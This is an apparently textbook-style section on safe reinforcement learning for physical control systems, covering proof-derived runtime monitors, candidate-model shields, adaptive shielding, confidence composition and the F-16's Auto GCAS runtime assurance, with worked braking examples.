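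The car example shows why parameters should be varied together. Without a margin, the car's shield tolerates no loss of braking. Suppose the designer adds a 5 m margin and the car has to brake from 20.2 m/s. Braking at 5.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² uses up 3.8 m of the margin, and an additional delay of 0.1 s uses up 2.0 m. The car tolerates either fault alone, so an engineer who tests one fault at a time would conclude that the margin is sufficient. With both faults, the car needs 5.8 m and hits the obstacle.

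## Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

A margin chosen in advance covers only the errors that the designer expected. While the car drives, software can compare its sensor measurements with the assumptions of the proof. Fulton and colleagues recommend doing this continually, because the rules that restrict a learner's actions depend on modelling assumptions that are often implicit. Such a monitor checks whether the car is behaving as assumed within its operational design domain, which limits where it may drive.

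### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), derive the monitor from the same model that the proof uses. The model is a hybrid program, a short program that combines control decisions with differential equations. Adapted from the stop-sign example of Fulton and colleagues, the safety claim for the car is

v² ≤ 2bd → [ ((brake ∪ accelerate); drive)* ] d ≥ 0,

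with these three parts:

- brake: a := −b
- accelerate: ?(2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv)); a := A
- drive: d′ = −v, v′ = a, for at most T seconds and only while v ≥ 0

The sign ∪ lets the controller choose either option, the semicolon means "then", the question mark introduces a test that must succeed, and the star allows any number of repetitions. The square brackets come from differential dynamic logic, a logic for such programs, and mean that d ≥ 0 holds in every state the program can reach. The whole formula therefore means that a car with enough room to stop at the start never hits the obstacle, however many decisions the controller makes. The test before accelerating is the earlier distance formula multiplied by 2b, so it again gives 36.0 m at 20 m/s.

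The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that every repetition of the loop preserves. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which describes the set C from the section on hard guarantees.

A method called ModelPlex then turns the program into arithmetic formulas that the car's computer can evaluate in every control period. The controller monitor checks an action before the car carries it out, as a shield does. The model monitor checks the previous step afterwards. If the car accelerated at A for t seconds, the model monitor requires

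v⁺ = v + At and d⁺ = d − vt − At²/2,

where v⁺ and d⁺ are the new measurements. These equations are the solution of the differential equations. ModelPlex also produces a proof that any step that passes the monitor is a step the model allows. The reverse may not hold, because some derivations simplify the formulas in a way that causes false alarms.

Equations this exact would fail at almost every step on a real car because of sensor noise. They would also fail if the brakes delivered 6.3 m/s² instead of 6, even though stronger braking makes the car safer. The designer therefore has to use ranges in the model. If full braking may deliver between 6 and 10 m/s², then 0.1 s of it must slow the car from 20 m/s to between 19.0 and 19.4 m/s. A speed of 19.6 m/s would mean the brakes are delivering only 4 m/s².

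### Learning while the model and the measurements agree

In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, if the previous step passed the model monitor, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. If that step failed, the learner may choose any action.

They prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if the environment is accurately modelled, meaning that every action the verified controller allows leads to a next state that the model allows. The theorem covers the whole learning process, and also the final policy if the designer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. It assumes that the model is accurate for all future steps, but the monitor can check only steps that have already happened. If the monitor has found no violations, the car has been safe so far, but the next step may still violate the model.

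There is an argument for lifting all restrictions after an alarm, because the verified actions may not help in situations the theorem doesn't cover. If a parked van starts rolling towards a stopped car, for example, the verified actions don't help, and the car may need to reverse, which the model excludes. On a wet road, which the theorem doesn't cover either, full braking is still the best action, but an unrestricted learner might accelerate instead.

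Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of one car following another. They trained the policy with Q-learning, a basic RL algorithm that stores an estimated return for each state and action, then ran it from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. In a second experiment, they shifted the distance between the cars by two units with 5% probability, which violates the model. The table shows the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

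| Environment | Learner | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Shifted at random | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Shifted at random | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented all crashes in the modelled environment, as the theorem requires, but the monitored policy still lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method falls behind less often than ordinary learning, but in their table it falls behind more than five times as often. The five crashes in the third row are an encouraging result for a case the theorem does not cover. However, the errors in that case were small and occasional, so the result may not hold on a wet road, which weakens the brakes at every step.

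They also tried rewarding the learner, after an alarm, for returning to states that fit the model. With a 50% chance of a shift, this reduced the number of starts that ended in a crash from 41 to 34. With a 5% chance, it reduced them from 3 to 2, which could easily be due to chance. Fulton and colleagues later called this approach not particularly principled, although it seems to work when errors are small and intermittent.

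### Several candidate models

A designer who doesn't know which model is right can prove safety for several. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. After every step, the algorithm discards the candidates that measurements contradict. The learner may take only actions that are safe under all remaining models.

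Suppose the car has two candidates, a dry road with full braking of 6 to 10 m/s² and a wet road with 4 to 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the wet candidate requires 53.0 m before the car may accelerate, so the shield enforces that distance at first. If one period of full braking then slows the car by 0.8 m/s, the brakes are delivering 8 m/s², which rules out the wet candidate and reduces the required distance to 36.0 m. The ranges need upper limits for this to work. If the wet candidate were only "at least 4 m/s²", strong braking would never rule it out.

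The safety theorem assumes that one of the initial candidate models is accurate. That model's monitor passes at every step, so the algorithm never discards it and permits only actions that are safe under it. The theorem also requires that every state have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates, which for the car is full braking.

An active version of the algorithm prefers actions that can rule out candidate models. It finds the accurate model with probability one if, in every state and for every wrong candidate, some action is safe under all candidates and would rule out the wrong one. Full braking could rule out a wrong candidate while the car is moving, but no action would reveal the road's grip while the car is parked.

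If none of the candidates is right, the guarantee fails. On ice with braking of 2 m/s², a single period of full braking contradicts both candidates and leaves the set empty. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining candidate. When no candidates remain, every action meets that condition, so the learner is unrestricted, as it is after an alarm in the 2018 method. A practical version would need an explicit fallback for an empty set.

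A changing road causes a similar problem. Once the car has ruled out the wet candidate, the algorithm does not bring it back when rain starts. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates at the start of each stage. This is safe only if the system is then in a safe starting state for the next stage. A car that enters a possibly wet stretch at 20 m/s, 36 m from the obstacle, doesn't meet this condition, because it needs 50 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s².

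The designer can create candidate models by changing a model and its proof together. Fulton and Platzer's library includes changes that replace an unknown parameter with a measured value, add a disturbance to the equations, or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The last change also makes the controller avoid the whole circle. Another method derives linear equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data. These tools make it easier to add candidates, but the designer still has to think of the right kind of change.

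In a simulated car-following task, an unknown factor multiplied the effect of the car's acceleration commands. It stayed constant within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method, and a higher total reward. The 2018 method had only one model, which lacked this factor, whereas the new method had the correct factor among its candidates. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of having the right candidate but doesn't show what happens without it. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another car and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. Fulton and Platzer report that their experiments support the theorems, but they translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the exact code they ran.

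### Adjusting the shield to the evidence

Other methods adjust a single safety rule instead of discarding whole models. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2019) computes a safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and learns bounds on the disturbance with a Gaussian process. As data accumulate, the bounds can narrow, which gives the learner more freedom. A Bayesian check compares new measurements with the bounds. If confidence in the bounds falls, the safety controller intervenes further from the edge of the safe set. In the paper's experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly without crashing and retreated from a strong disturbance.

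The resulting guarantee combines a worst-case proof for disturbances within the bounds with a probability that the bounds are correct. This probability depends on how well the Gaussian process describes the disturbance, so the earlier doubts about kernels apply here too. Intervening earlier also requires enough remaining distance. A car that detects weak brakes 30 m from the obstacle can no longer start braking at 50 m.

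*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols in the proof for quantities the designer doesn't know. The proof of the car's formula, for example, works for every positive b. The shield can start with b = 4 m/s² and require 53.0 m at 20 m/s. If measurements support a lower bound of 5 m/s², the required distance falls to 42.8 m without a new proof. Shields that re-estimate transition probabilities, by contrast, have to solve the model again after each update.

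The shield has to derive the bound on b in a statistically sound way. The car is then safe with at least the probability that all bounds used during the trip are correct, provided that the equations have the right form and the statistical assumptions about the measurements hold. For instance, if b changes between two road surfaces, the designer has to model this change, because otherwise measurements from the old surface are not reliable evidence about b on the new one.

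A proof usually needs several assumptions to hold at once, and the monitor for each one may output a confidence instead of a yes or no. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) combine these confidences in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They first write a logical formula over the assumptions that is sufficient for safety, then build a calibrated monitor for each assumption. If a monitor is calibrated, its assumption holds in, for example, 95% of the cases where it outputs 95% confidence. A composition function suited to the formula then combines the monitors' outputs into a confidence in the whole guarantee.

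Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and the monitors give 90% confidence that the brakes are strong enough and 80% that the range error is at most 1 m. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 0.9 · 0.8 = 72%. Otherwise it can be as low as 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 70%, or as high as 80% if the range error is never within its limit when the brakes are weak. The method bounds how well calibrated and how conservative the combined monitor is. These bounds depend on the calibration of the individual monitors and on how the assumptions are related, and monitors calibrated on dry roads may be poorly calibrated on snow. The combined confidence is only a warning, so the designer still has to decide what the car does when the confidence falls.

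### Runtime assurance and the F-16

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller operate a system under a monitor that can override it. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, in which a switch transfers control to a fallback controller when a violation is imminent. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that this is attractive for learned controllers because, as with a shield, engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety proof, although the guarantee still depends on the model.

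Their main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the F-16 fighter jet has carried since 2014. The main controller is a human pilot, not a learned policy, but the architecture is the same. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS took over, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

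The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery manoeuvre began now. It starts the manoeuvre when this path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain on a stored map, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify and easier for pilots to understand. The prediction depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model and the map, and generally becomes less accurate further into the future.

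The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. It also leaves deliberate gaps in the protection. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The 2016 rescue shows that such a system can save a life, but one rescue is not enough to establish how often it would fail.

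### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor can prevent an accident only if a safe action still exists when it raises the alarm. In the earlier wet-road example, the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s², and full braking begins at 20.2 m/s with 34.0 m left. One control period later, the car is moving at 19.8 m/s, but the model allows at most 19.6 m/s, so a perfect model monitor raises the alarm immediately. The car now needs 49.0 m to stop and has only 32.0 m left. It is already braking as hard as it can, so it hits the obstacle just as fast as it would without a monitor.

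To prevent the collision, the alarm has to come when a car travelling at 20 m/s is at least 50 m from the obstacle. That is 14 m, or 0.7 s, before the shield would first restrict acceleration. A later alarm does not restore the guarantee, but it can still reduce harm. For example, an alarm at 45 m, followed by immediate full braking, would reduce the impact speed to 6.3 m/s.

The designer could require the car to keep enough distance for braking at 4 m/s² until measurements show that the road is dry, as the candidate-model method does. This guarantees safety only if the road stays dry afterwards. If grip can drop without warning, the car must always keep the longer distance, and the monitor then adds no protection against this fault.

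Monitoring is more useful for faults that develop slowly. Suppose hot brakes lose 0.01 m/s² of deceleration per °C and heat up by 1 °C per second on a long descent. If the monitor raises an alarm when full braking has fallen to 6.5 m/s², the car has 50 s before full braking falls below the assumed 6 m/s². That is enough time to slow down, provided that something measures the brakes' full strength during the descent.

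### Assumptions that ordinary driving never tests

That last condition is often unmet because a car rarely uses its full braking force. Suppose it drives for an hour without braking harder than 2 m/s². All 36,000 steps pass the model monitor, but they would also pass if full braking delivered only 4 m/s². The record is good evidence about gentle driving, but it provides no evidence for the assumption about full braking force that an emergency stop depends on.

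A deliberate brake test would provide this evidence. With perfect sensors, one control period is enough, because the speed falls by at least 0.6 m/s if the assumption is true and by only 0.4 m/s on the wet road. With a speed error of up to 0.5 m/s per reading, the measured difference between two readings can be wrong by 1 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor may then object only if the measured fall in speed is less than 6t − 1 after t seconds of braking. On the wet road, the measured fall can be as high as 4t + 1, so detection is certain only when

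4t + 1 < 6t − 1, or t > 1 s.

A test that long slows a car with good brakes by at least 6 m/s, which will disturb passengers and the driver behind. The car also has to perform the test while it still has room to stop with weak brakes. Even then, the result applies only to the tested road surface, and braking could be weaker 30 m further on if there is oil.

Some false assumptions do not show up in the measurements. Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that the learner observes the full state. If the camera misses a parked van, the car's measured motion still matches the model until the car hits the van. Detecting such an error requires redundant sensors or a monitor for the perception system.

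### Shared failures and false alarms

The fallback controller may depend on the same assumption that failed. On the wet road, the alarm triggers full braking, which the water has made less effective. Steering around the obstacle relies on the same tyres, so it is not an independent alternative. To remain valid, a fallback has to rely on something else, such as a lower speed chosen before the wet stretch.

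Auto GCAS addresses this problem by monitoring the systems that support it. If the inertial navigation system fails, an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements therefore forbid activation while a supporting subsystem has failed. This prevents the system from causing a crash but leaves an unconscious pilot without protection. Runtime assurance also adds hardware and software that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough.

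Making a monitor more sensitive gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Suppose the brakes are too weak on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor detects 99% of these cases but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal trips. In 100,000 trips, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, the false ones may cause rear-end collisions.

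People may also switch off a system that interrupts them without good reason. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. The designers therefore wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have done so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 s before the moment when a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground.

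The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where a false alarm only delays the passengers but a missed person can be injured. The designer could have the car slow gently when a reading is doubtful and brake fully only when a collision is imminent. Slowing gently makes false alarms less harmful, but it needs a longer warning time.
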